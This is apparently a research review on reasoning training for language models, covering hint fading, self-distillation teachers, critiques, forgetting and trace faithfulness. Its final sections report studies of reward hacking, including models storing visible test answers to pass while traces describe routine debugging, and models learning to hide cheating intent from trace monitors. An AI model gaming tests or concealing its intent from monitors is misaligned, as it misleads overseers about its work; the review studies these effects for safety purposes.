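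This can matter when correct answers are hard to find by chance, as in an artificial task where the model had to write a chain of 16 linked steps and a random answer would be right about once in 65,000 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. AdaBack learned the task in fewer than 700 training steps, while Xi and colleagues' mixture of starting points had not fully learned it after more than 16,000.

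AdaBack and the mixture scored closer together on real mathematics problems. With a 1-billion-parameter model, AdaBack scored 9.0% and the mixture 6.6% on the hardest dataset, but on the easiest the mixture scored 41.5% and AdaBack 39.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores differed by one percentage point or less. AdaBack also did no better than ordinary training when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems. Adjusting help to the learner may be most useful when problems are long and hard. However, Amani and colleagues also suggest that the easiest dataset suited the mixture because its solutions divide cleanly into steps.

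Other methods reduce the help on a preset schedule. *LANG* (2026), a method for reasoning in several languages, starts with a complete reasoning trace and shortens it to nothing along a cosine curve, with adjustments for languages that are harder for the model. Robert and Qader describe two more methods, Prefix-RFT and UFT, that shorten a partial solution over time. They cite UFT's theoretical argument that a weak model without initial help can take exponentially long to find a good solution. This argument supports starting with help, but it doesn't by itself show that gradually reducing help is better than using a steady mixture of helped and unhelped attempts.

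Fading can also apply to what a teacher sees in self-distillation. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ATESD, which always gives the teacher the final answer but varies the share of the reference reasoning it sees. A small controller sets that share for the next few updates. Its reward is higher if the student's predictions move closer to the teacher's over the next 20 updates, and if the teacher still assigns high probability to the reference solution.

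Han and colleagues compared several ways of setting how much of the reasoning the teacher sees when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. On AIME 2024, the student scored 57.2% when the teacher saw all of the reasoning, 57.4% when it saw half, 54.9% when the share varied at random, and 59.2% when a controller chose the share. With an earlier version of the controller, rewarded only for immediate progress, the student scored 52.2%, so changing the share poorly can be worse than keeping it constant. The successful controller settled on a moderate share and did not reduce it to zero.

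This only weakly supports adjusting the help, because the gain over the best constant share was less than 2 points on a test of thirty problems. Across three tests and three model sizes, ATESD improved on ordinary self-distillation by 1.0 to 2.3 points, but the baseline scores came from Zhao and colleagues' earlier paper. Han and colleagues also found that showing the teacher all the reasoning worked best for easy problems, while showing it the least reasoning worked best for hard ones. Research on people would suggest the reverse, since beginners usually benefit most from detailed help.

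*Teach to Learn* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, and its results favor a form of fading. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reducing the weight of hint-based training in response to data collected during training worked better than keeping the weight constant or using either of two preset schedules. The model also scored higher when it trained on hints written by its current version (50.2) than on hints that Qwen3-8B had written in advance (48.1).

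Some evidence supports adjusting help to the learner, but little suggests that removing it on a fixed schedule works better than keeping it constant. POPE and H2R both improved unaided performance without gradually removing help. Qu and colleagues say that POPE doesn't need a schedule, though they don't directly compare it with a version that has one. Many successful methods instead give the model regular practice without help. POPE does so in half of its prompts for hard problems, and HiLL and SAGE remove hints from a problem as soon as the student solves it unaided. A useful experiment would keep the total amounts of help and unaided practice the same and change only their order.

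### Transfer to other subjects

Most of these studies train models on mathematics and test them on other mathematics problems. HiLL provides some of the better evidence of transfer beyond mathematics. Training used only mathematics, yet average accuracy across GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) rose from 46.7% to 51.0% for the Qwen model and from 22.5% to 35.3% for the Llama model.

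Hints produced only part of this improvement. Ordinary GRPO raised the Llama model's score to 33.1%, so most of that model's improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. Qwen reached 47.4% with GRPO, and HiLL added another 3.6 points, slightly more than it added in mathematics. Many questions in both tests require calculation, so the models may have improved mainly on those. Separate scores for subjects with little mathematics would show how far the improvement extends.

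The evidence elsewhere is mixed, perhaps because transfer depends on what two tasks have in common. Liu and colleagues found transfer across retail and airline customer service, where looking up information before acting is useful in both. Training on Countdown, which involves combining a few numbers, brought Kaur and colleagues' instruction-tuned models no average gain in competition mathematics, where that skill is only a small part of the work.

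Gains also depend on the type of task. Robert and Qader cite *Denser ≠ Better*, a study in which training on a teacher's full reasoning helped with tasks that need only short reasoning, such as using tools, but lowered performance in mathematics and science. A method that works for a coding agent's tool calls may therefore not work for long proofs, or vice versa.

### Losing earlier skills

Training can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Robert and Qader discuss four studies relevant to whether self-distillation reduces or worsens this forgetting.

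According to *RL's Razor*, how much a model forgets depends mainly on how far training moves it from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the new task. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find a solution close to the original model, while training it to copy other text can move it much further.

To compare POPE with copying, Qu and colleagues trained their model to reproduce complete human-written solutions to the hard problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. After reinforcement learning on the same problems without guidance, its accuracy was 49.6%. The copied solutions were correct, but their style was far from the model's own.

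Self-distillation also uses the model's own attempts, so it might preserve earlier skills. A study of one self-distillation method, SDFT, found that it caused less forgetting than ordinary training on examples. But *Denser ≠ Better* found that self-distillation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, and that performance could collapse when a model used it to learn a series of tasks.

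Robert and Qader point out that these two findings are compatible because they compare self-distillation with different methods. Self-distillation could cause less forgetting than copying examples but more than reinforcement learning. A correction at every token gives the model much less freedom than a single score at the end, so it may push the model further from its starting point.

Hübotter and colleagues' results do not fit this ranking. In their tests on tasks outside the training data, self-distillation damaged earlier skills less than GRPO did. Robert and Qader suggest that the number of tasks may matter, since Hübotter and colleagues trained on one task and *Denser ≠ Better* used several in sequence. Small losses could add up over a series of tasks, or a teacher that is a copy of the model could pass on its own deterioration. The studies also differ in other ways, so the conflict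 remains unresolved.

Some methods try to limit the damage. DPH-RL, a reinforcement learning method, keeps the model close to its original predictions on problems it could already solve and lets it change freely on the others. CaMOPD alternates between updates that restore general skills and updates that preserve a specialized one, because the two often cancel each other out when combined.

If moving further from the original model causes forgetting, correcting one turn should cause less of it than correcting a whole attempt, because it directly trains far fewer predictions. But a strong correction to a few tokens could still change the model a lot. A trainer could test this by applying each kind of correction until both produced the same gain on the new task, then comparing how much each had reduced performance on older tasks.

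## What a useful correction contains

The clearest losses in thinking models came from teachers that had a complete solution in their context. In Kaur and colleagues' comparison, the same larger model helped the student when given only the problem and did harm when also given the solution. This suggests that the solution caused the losses, rather than correction itself. If so, a teacher with more suitable information could correct mistakes without discouraging the student from checking its work, but the comparison doesn't show what that information should be.

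### How the teacher's predictions change at a mistake

A solution that helps a teacher correct mistakes should change the teacher's predictions most where the student goes wrong, and should make the student's faulty text less likely. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on failed attempts by three models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, at logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked the faulty sentences in each attempt, and the researchers kept those that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 judged wrong. For attempts by the two OLMo models, Claude Sonnet 5 had also marked the sentences, so GPT-5.2 was the only independent judge. Each model then scored its own attempts with and without help in the context.

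The researchers took two measurements at each token:

- Localization is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions with and without the help. It should be higher at a mistake.
- Correction is the change in the log probability of the token the student wrote. It should be negative at a mistake.

A worked solution in the context can change a teacher's predictions even if it is irrelevant. Ichihara and colleagues found that solutions to other problems could improve a student. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement with a placebo, a solution of about the same length to another problem, and subtracted the result. The difference reflects what the original solution contributes about this particular problem.

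The researchers then compared the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence with similar stretches after sound sentences earlier in the attempt. The error-span Z is the difference in standard deviations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a signal averages 0.40 after sound sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.48 after the mistake. The error-span Z is then (0.48 − 0.40)/0.10 = 0.8. They also subtracted the score they got by treating a random sound sentence as the mistake, so zero means no reaction specific to the error.

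The table gives the range of average scores across the three sets of problems.

| Measurement | What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think | OLMo-3-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | The solution | −0.17 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Localization | A critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.75 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.20 |
| Localization | The model's own critique | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
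| Correction | The solution | −0.14 to 0.17 | −0.08 to 0.00 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Correction | A critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.90 to −0.54 | −0.59 to −0.29 | −0.62 to −0.43 |
| Correction | The model's own critique | −0.14 to −0.07 | −0.18 to −0.14 | −0.42 to −0.01 |

Giving the teacher the solution barely changed its predictions at the student's mistakes. No model passed both tests on any set of problems. On the hardest mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B assigned a slightly higher probability to the text after a mistake when it had the solution. A larger teacher did not help, since the solution changed Qwen3-8B's predictions just as little when it scored the smaller model's attempts. The researchers found the same pattern on a separate set of mistakes that people had labeled.

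The solution-based signal, averaged over a whole attempt, also did not reliably separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. That test covered only 28 to 49 problems in each set, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The error-span test is strict because the placebo removes any general benefit of having worked mathematics in the context. That benefit may account for much of what self-distillation achieves. A score near zero therefore means that the solution reveals little about the particular mistake, but training with the solution may still help.

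### Writing a critique before scoring

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake takes a search, in which the model has to compare the attempt with the solution until it finds where the reasoning fails. A teacher that only scores an existing attempt writes nothing, so it never carries out that comparison. Their alternative, critique-conditioned self-distillation, adds a step in which a model writes its findings down:

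1. A critic reads the problem, the solution and the failed attempt. It lists up to five mistakes, with a short quotation and a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. The teacher receives the problem and the critique in place of the solution.
3. The teacher scores the student's attempt as in ordinary self-distillation.

In one logic puzzle, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Liam says, "It is not the case that Yara is a knave if and ..." Yara must be exactly one of the two, so Liam's statement is true and he is a knight. The student model, Qwen3-1.7B, overlooked the "not" and concluded that he was a knave. GPT-5.2 quoted the faulty step and explained that Liam's statement is always true. When Qwen3-1.7B criticized its own attempt, it quoted parts of its final answer, called most of them correct, and ended by writing out the reference answer.

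That difference was typical. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of Qwen3-1.7B's failed attempts, depending on the problem set. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own failed attempts, and some of those hits may be luck, since a critic could name five places.

The strongest results in the table therefore depend on a much more capable critic. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques produced about a quarter of the localization that GPT-5.2's did, and in mathematics their effect on the faulty text was too small to distinguish from zero. OLMo-3-32B-Think's critiques of its own work localized mistakes more clearly, at roughly half the strength of GPT-5.2's. So there is good evidence that a scoring teacher can use a critique, but weaker evidence that a small model can write a useful one. Every critic also saw the solution, so these results don't show that a model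 can correct itself unaided.

The researchers then separated the effect of quoting a mistake from the effect of explaining it. Localization depended mainly on the quotations and hardly changed without the explanations. Making the faulty text less likely depended more on the explanations, most clearly with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Full critiques gave it correction scores of −0.96 to −0.62, while quotations alone gave −0.22 to +0.21. In Composer 2.5's training, Cursor chooses the turn to correct, so the reminder only has to supply the better alternative.

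Critiques also made the teacher more likely to predict words of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But", where the student had made a mistake. After a mistake in a logic puzzle, such a word was the teacher's top prediction at 23.9% of the positions examined when it had a critique, compared with 4.9% when it had the solution. After sound sentences, the figure with a critique was 7.7%. A teacher with the right information can therefore encourage doubt mainly where the student needs it, which is evidence against the idea that correction always suppresses checking.

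It is less clear that this produces a better student. Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on 300 larger ones. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding critique-based corrections raised this by 5.5 points, and adding a signal from a teacher given the solution raised it by 5.8. Using both raised it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote the critiques itself. So critiques were far better on the error-span measure but no better in training, although the two kinds of help seem to complement each other. The solution-based method also used outcome rewards to decide whether to encourage or discourage each attempt, which may have offset the teacher's errors in assessing individual steps.

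This experiment used an instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't settle whether critiques avoid the harm to thinking models. The researchers did train a thinking model, but on only four very hard puzzles. GRPO solved one of them, and training with the model's own critiques solved two of the other three. Comparing solution-based and critique-based training on a thinking model, with thousands of problems and long attempts, would be much more informative.

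### Feedback that keeps the student's correct steps

A reference solution may use different notation or a different method from the student's, even when the student is right. A teacher given that solution can then make the student's correct text less likely just because the wording differs. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tried to avoid this by rewriting the student's own attempt. When the answer was wrong, a frozen 32-billion-parameter critic copied the steps before the first mistake, replaced the faulty step with a correct one in the student's style, and continued to the answer. The teacher then scored the original attempt with access to this corrected version.

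Gensyn's summary of the study, also titled *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, illustrates the goal with a short program that has one equals sign where Python needs two. When the feedback identifies the faulty line, the teacher's predictions change most around the bug and much less for most of the program.

The form of the feedback had unexpected effects. If the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it, the teacher still tended to make that step less likely. If the critic quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher made the wrong step more likely. Kara and Ersoy suggest, but did not directly test, that this comes from induction heads, parts of a language model that tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the context. Copying the correct steps and leaving out the wrong one would make use of this tendency.

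Maniparambil and colleagues' critiques quote the student's mistakes in at most ten words and with an explanation. Copying still seems to have interfered in one of their tests on human-labeled mistakes, where the critique made one model's faulty text less likely only after the researchers excluded the tokens that the critique had quoted.

Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and tested it without feedback on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each.

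| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | Solved at least once in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation with step-aligned feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Step-aligned feedback beat the reference solution by 5.3 points in average accuracy and GRPO by 16.1. The first comparison is more useful because both versions used the same student, training method and settings. But the test was small, and the 5.3-point gain represents 19 more correct attempts out of 360 and only one more problem solved at least once.

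Self-distillation's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret. For each measure, Kara and Ersoy reported the best result each method reached on the test problems at any point in training. By the end of training, the lead was only about 8 points. The teacher also had thinking turned on while the student had it off, which can raise scores considerably even when the teacher has no extra information.

The researchers also chose problems that suited this kind of feedback. The student could solve each one occasionally, but in fewer than five of 16 attempts, and the critic could solve it too. When an attempt had no promising steps to keep, the critic in effect wrote a new solution, and the teacher's signal was similar to the one produced with the reference solution. Step-aligned feedback may therefore help most when the student is nearly right, which is also when repairing a single step worked well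 in InT.

### Comparing kinds of help

Other studies test a wider range of what the teacher sees. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with bare answers and with hints averaging fewer than 40 tokens. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) used the first half of a solution and a weakened signal from the rest. Robert and Qader also cite *DOPD*, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one, and a study of rubrics, which list the qualities of a good answer without giving one.

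| What the teacher saw | Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Self-distillation, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mathematics | Within 0.2 points of a full solution | Tian and colleagues |
| Final answer | Stronger model teaching a weaker one, C-Eval exam questions | 59.5, compared with 63.0 without help | *DOPD* |
| Full solution | Self-distillation, five thinking models, mathematics | 0.8 to 6.4 points below the untrained model | Kaur and colleagues |
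| Half a solution, plus a weakened signal from the rest | Self-distillation, 7 billion parameters, mathematics, code, science and medicine | 2.3 points above a full solution | Zhang |
| A plan, as step-by-step hints without the working | Stronger model teaching a weaker one, C-Eval exam questions | 71.3, compared with 63.0 without help | *DOPD* |
| Rubric | Self-distillation | More varied answers, little gain in accuracy | Robert and Qader |
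| The student's attempt with its mistakes corrected | Self-distillation, 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 5.3 points above a full solution | Kara and Ersoy |
| Error messages and test results | Self-distillation, 8 billion parameters, programming | 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO | Hübotter and colleagues |

The rows have different baselines, so their results can't be ranked. The largest contrast, between hints and answers in *DOPD*, comes from a teacher that was also a stronger model than the student. That teacher may have filled in steps that the hints left out, which a copy of the student might not be able to do. The result for execution feedback comes from comparing two training methods, so it doesn't show that error messages work better than solutions. AMPLE-MATH compared six forms of help on the same problems and found only small differences.

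Two correct solutions to the same problem can lead to different corrections. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, kept the problem and the student's text fixed and changed only the solution the teacher saw. In one example, the teacher's five most likely next tokens under each solution had only one token in common. A student can't learn a general rule from details that depend on which solution the teacher happened to see.

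Saadi and Wang's remedy is to hide random parts of the solution, score the attempt with several of these partial versions, and average the teacher's predictions. Averaging four versions made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of 500 problems. They also report better results than from training with the full solution.

### Help that the student could reconstruct

Robert and Qader's rule that help is safe if the student could reconstruct it unaided may explain such differences. They support it with RMA, a robotics method in which the student learns to infer the hidden information from its own history instead of copying it. For language models, the rule suggests that a bare answer is the most dangerous form of help, followed by a full solution, reasoning without the answer, a plan, and a rubric, and that feedback on errors is among the safest. They acknowledge that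 the evidence for this order is incomplete.

Tian and colleagues ran the best test of part of it. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same problems and changed only the teacher's input. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using the best result during training for each competition.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
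|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model, for comparison* | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A way to frame the problem, without a method | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The two larger models did somewhat better with short hints than with full solutions. Repeated training runs support this for the framing and category hints, which beat full solutions by an average of 0.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose which result to report. But giving these models the answer, supposedly the riskiest help, worked as well as giving them the full solution. The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it couldn't use a brief hint. On four tests of other skills, no kind of help was consistently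 best.

Kaur and colleagues' finding that the answer alone did less harm than the full solution also conflicts with the proposed order. The advantage of step-aligned feedback over the reference solution conflicts with it too. This advantage more likely comes from following the student's own work. It can't come from hiding the final answer, because the corrected attempt normally includes it.

The rule is also hard to apply, because whether a student could reconstruct the help depends on its ability and how long it has to think. The output of a program may be easy to work out if the program has ten lines and impossible in practice if it has ten thousand, so no fixed order of risk will hold in every case.

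The rule does separate clear cases. A model can learn to consult a list of tools at the start of its session, but it can't learn a password that only its teacher saw. For less clear cases, a researcher could measure how often the student produces each kind of help when asked to, then test whether that rate predicts the gain from training. HiLL's hint reliance comes close to such a measure, because it estimates how much a successful attempt depends on the hint.

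### Filtering the signal from a full solution

Trainers often have solutions but no good critic, so several methods try to make it safer to use a teacher that has seen the solution. One sign of the risk is that trained students sometimes refer to a "reference solution" they have never seen. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), such references became steadily more common over 100 steps of self-distillation, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The references are unusually direct evidence of hint dependence, because the student writes as if it could see the solution.

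Zhang's method, AR-OPD, starts with the predictions of a teacher that has seen only the first half of the solution and moves them part of the way toward those of a teacher that has seen all of it. Suppose the half-informed teacher gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.90. Moving 60% of the way on a logarithmic scale gives a target of about 0.76, if only one other token is possible. The method reduced shortcuts, such as giving a result before deriving it, by 21.7%. It beat training on the full solution by 2.3 points on average, and by up to 7.2 points on long problems. But Zhang tested an instruction-tuned model with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and the harm to thinking models appears mainly in much longer answers.

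Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, subtract the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. They show one copy of the teacher the problem and the solution, and another copy the solution without the problem. At its basic setting, the target is

target ∝ original probability × (probability with both / probability with the solution alone)

Suppose the untrained model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20 and both copies of the teacher give it 0.02. The ratio between the two copies is then 1, so the target stays close to 0.20 and training should do little to reduce the student's checking. The method improved on both the untrained model and ordinary self-distillation across four thinking models, which makes it one of the more relevant remedies. But it may discard useful guidance, because a solution contains sound mathematics as well as shortcuts, and a teacher can often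 infer the problem from the solution.

*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subtraction between a teacher that sees a correct solution and one that sees an incorrect attempt. Both kinds of text make the teacher more concise and confident, so much of that shift cancels out. Training Qwen3-4B on the difference steadily improved its accuracy on six mathematics tests. Training it only to match the teacher with the correct solution shortened its answers and left accuracy about the same. Training the model to move away from a teacher that sees a solution, without outcome rewards, switched it into its thinking mode and then made its answers so long that accuracy collapsed.

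*DemoPSD* (2026) keeps the full solution but follows the teacher less closely at tokens where its predictions differ greatly from the student's. The method beat SDPO and GRPO in four scientific fields, and the model's predictions stayed more varied during training. But a large difference can mean either that the teacher is relying on information the student lacks or that the student has made a serious mistake. For example, when a student calls a missing tool, the predictions of a teacher with the list of tools will differ greatly from the student's. A rule that weakens the correction wherever predictions differ could weaken it in this case, where the student needs it.

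## Whether corrected reasoning traces are true accounts

Accuracy scores show whether a correction improved a model's answers, but people also read reasoning traces to learn how the model reached those answers. Some developers have a second model, called a monitor, check the traces for signs of misbehavior. Step-level correction changes the text of the traces, so it could improve the answers while making the traces a less reliable account of how the model reached them.

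### Valid, faithful and detectable

A trace is valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An influence is detectable if someone reading the trace can tell that it affected the answer. Researchers usually call this property monitorability.

Suppose a model has memorized that 17 × 24 is 408. A user asks for the working, and the model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Every step is valid, but the model would have answered 408 without them, so the trace isn't a faithful account of how it got the answer. To test this, a researcher could change the 68 to 58 and let the model finish. A model that relied on its written steps would answer 398, while this one would still answer 408.

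A trace can also be faithful but contain an invalid step, as when a model really computes 17 × 4 as 58 and so answers 398. Whether a reader notices a problem depends on the reader as well as the trace. If the prompt mentions that a professor guessed 398 and the model adopts that number, an attentive reader could notice this from a trace that mentions the professor, but a careless one may still miss it.

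*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, also distinguishes valid traces from faithful ones. It recommends that authors who use traces as evidence of reasoning test whether the traces are faithful instead of assuming they are.

### From checking steps to supplying answers

Early work on step feedback dealt with validity. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They then had people look for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer.

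The model wrote 96 attempts at each problem, and a second model picked the best. When both models had trained only on final answers, 12.4% of the chosen solutions with correct final answers contained a reasoning mistake. The rate was 3.5% when the first model had learned from human-written solutions and the second from ratings of individual steps. The share of wrong final answers differed much less, at 16.6% with final-answer training and 14.1% with the other method. The rates of reasoning mistakes are rough because annotators often disagreed, but the difference between them is large.

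Learning from human solutions and using a second model to pick the best attempt both lowered the rate. When the researchers instead took a solution with the most common answer, the rate was 19.8% after training on final answers and 11.4% after training on human solutions. A selecting model trained only on final answers reduced the 11.4% rate to 4.4%, almost as low as with step ratings. The selecting model's ratings agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. None of these figures measures faithfulness, because the annotators judged whether each step was right and could not tell whether the model had used it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step feedback to address a similar mismatch in reinforcement learning, discarding attempts in which the quality of the reasoning and the final result disagree.

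STaR, which trains a model on its own successful explanations, raises the question of faithfulness more directly. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) marked the correct answer in the prompt for questions their model got wrong, and asked it for an explanation. They then removed the mark and trained the model on the result, as if it had needed no help. One sample question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The explanation is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. This reasoning is sensible, but the correct answer was already marked when it was written.

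The method brought a 6-billion-parameter model to 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. But Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the explanations reflect the model's internal processing. When they left the marks showing the right answer in some training examples, the model seemed to learn only that the marked answer was always right.

### What a supplied answer does to the reasoning

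Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a supplied answer shapes the reasoning that a model writes for it. They used three measures:

- Lexical anchoring is the extent to which distinctive words from the answer appear in the trace.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. If the entropy at one position is 1.2 without the answer and 0.7 with it, that position contributes 0.5 to the average.
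- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer.

They compared several instructions for writing the trace. The scores below are on a common scale, and lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
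| The same, in stronger words | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it, though they did not test this directly. The outline worked better. It lists steps such as "calculate the ratio" without values, which gives the model something other than the answer to follow.

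The result is a reason for caution about instructions like Yu and Gorlla's, which told the teacher to apply a correction silently. But their teacher only scored an existing attempt, and the effect may differ when a model isn't writing the text.

Training on such explanations can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 after training on explanations written by a larger model that could see the answer. When the explanations came from a teacher trained to write outlines first, accuracy fell only to 44.2%. Some of the loss probably came from the training questions, which were general chat requests with little advanced mathematics. Peng and colleagues could measure how much by comparing AIME results after training on reasoning written for the same questions without the answer, but they report no such comparison.

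The three measures describe the training text, not the traces that the student later writes. After training, the student has no supplied answer to justify. It could still settle on a guess early and defend it with the same confidence, but this experiment did not test for that.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the student's own traces, comparing one model before and after it learned from another model's medical reasoning. Its answers became more accurate, but its individual steps became less factually reliable. The model still hedged more on the weaker steps within a trace, but its hedging did not reveal the overall decline. These findings, too, concern the validity of the reasoning. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which students kept their gains even when the training explanations were shuffled or came after the answer, so a student can evidently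 benefit from explanations without learning to reason by them.

### How correction could weaken faithfulness

A self-distillation teacher that sees a reference solution is much like the model that wrote explanations for known answers. Its predictions favor text that leads to that solution, whether or not the student's work so far supports it. If the student learns to state a conclusion before working out the reasons for it, the reasoning that follows may only justify that conclusion.

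Inserting an insight that the model did not derive creates a different problem, because the trace then gives a false account of where the idea came from. InT inserts such insights as replacement steps, and the method in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* inserts hints reworded to sound like the solver's own thoughts. The answer may still depend on the inserted idea, since inserted text can strongly affect what follows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into the traces of three models to steer them away from something that they included in over 99% of their ordinary responses. With the inserted text, DeepSeek-R1 included it about 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the wording, and two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. If a student model later produces such an idea unaided and uses it to reach the answer, that part of the trace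 is faithful, even though the idea first came from a tutor.

Correction can also remove expressions of doubt, as Kim and colleagues found with teachers that saw full solutions. If the model is still unsure, leaving out its doubt misleads readers. But in their experiments the model's predictions also became more certain, so its traces may have reflected real overconfidence. Traces can also become more faithful while expressing less doubt. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could follow to the same answer. The model's traces became more faithful by the paper's measures, and also more direct, with less backtracking.

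The last risk comes from training the wording of the trace directly, as self-distillation does. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from 2025. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that training on outcomes improved faithfulness at first but then stopped helping. Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized models for writing about reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), and the models learned to hide their intent while continuing to cheat.

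Correcting a line of algebra is less risky than such a penalty, because it changes the model's method as well as its description of that method. Training is more likely to make a trace misleading when it changes only the description, which step-level correction could do if the hint is about how the model should present its reasoning.

### Making the answer depend on the written steps

Correction could also make traces more faithful by teaching a model to reach its answers through sound written steps. In InT's tests before training, the model succeeded far more often when it continued from a replacement step than from the error, so the written step affected the answer. If training strengthens that effect, changing a step in the trained model's trace should change its answer more often than it did before training.

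Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to strengthen the connection directly. In their account, information in a faithful trace flows from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, with no shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. They set three conditions, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer:

- Sufficiency means that the trace determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
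- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity means that changing the trace changes the answer.

The trace for 17 × 24 meets the first two conditions because it leads to 408 and includes everything a reader would need. It fails the third because the model would answer 408 without the trace. A trace that leaves out the professor's guess fails on completeness, because the guess was in the prompt and affected the answer.

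Jia and colleagues estimate how much the answer depends on each part of the text by calculating how sensitive it is to a small change in the model's representation of each token. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer itself, the trace accounts for 60% of the total and the prompt for 20%. In a check on two models, the one that more often acknowledged misleading information in the prompt scored higher on this measure. Another measure, based on hiding the trace from the model, ranked the two in the wrong order.

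Their most consistent training method, CoT Gradient, keeps the attempts and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. It changes only the weight update, to which just the tokens in the trace may contribute directly. They tested it in three settings:

1. A 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems whose prompts included a guess by a "Stanford professor," correct 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to copy the guess, even when it was wrong, and rarely mention it. CoT Gradient made the guess appear in the trace more often and substantially improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.
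2. A 4-billion-parameter model repaired faulty programs and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. It learned to store the answers to those tests, so it passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training its traces described routine debugging. CoT Gradient did not stop the cheating, but the stored answers usually appeared in the trace, where a reader could find them. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.
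3. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without any guesses in its prompts, then took a test that included wrong ones. It followed them about equally often under both methods. Among the answers that did so, traces mentioned the guess less and less as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of them reflected it.

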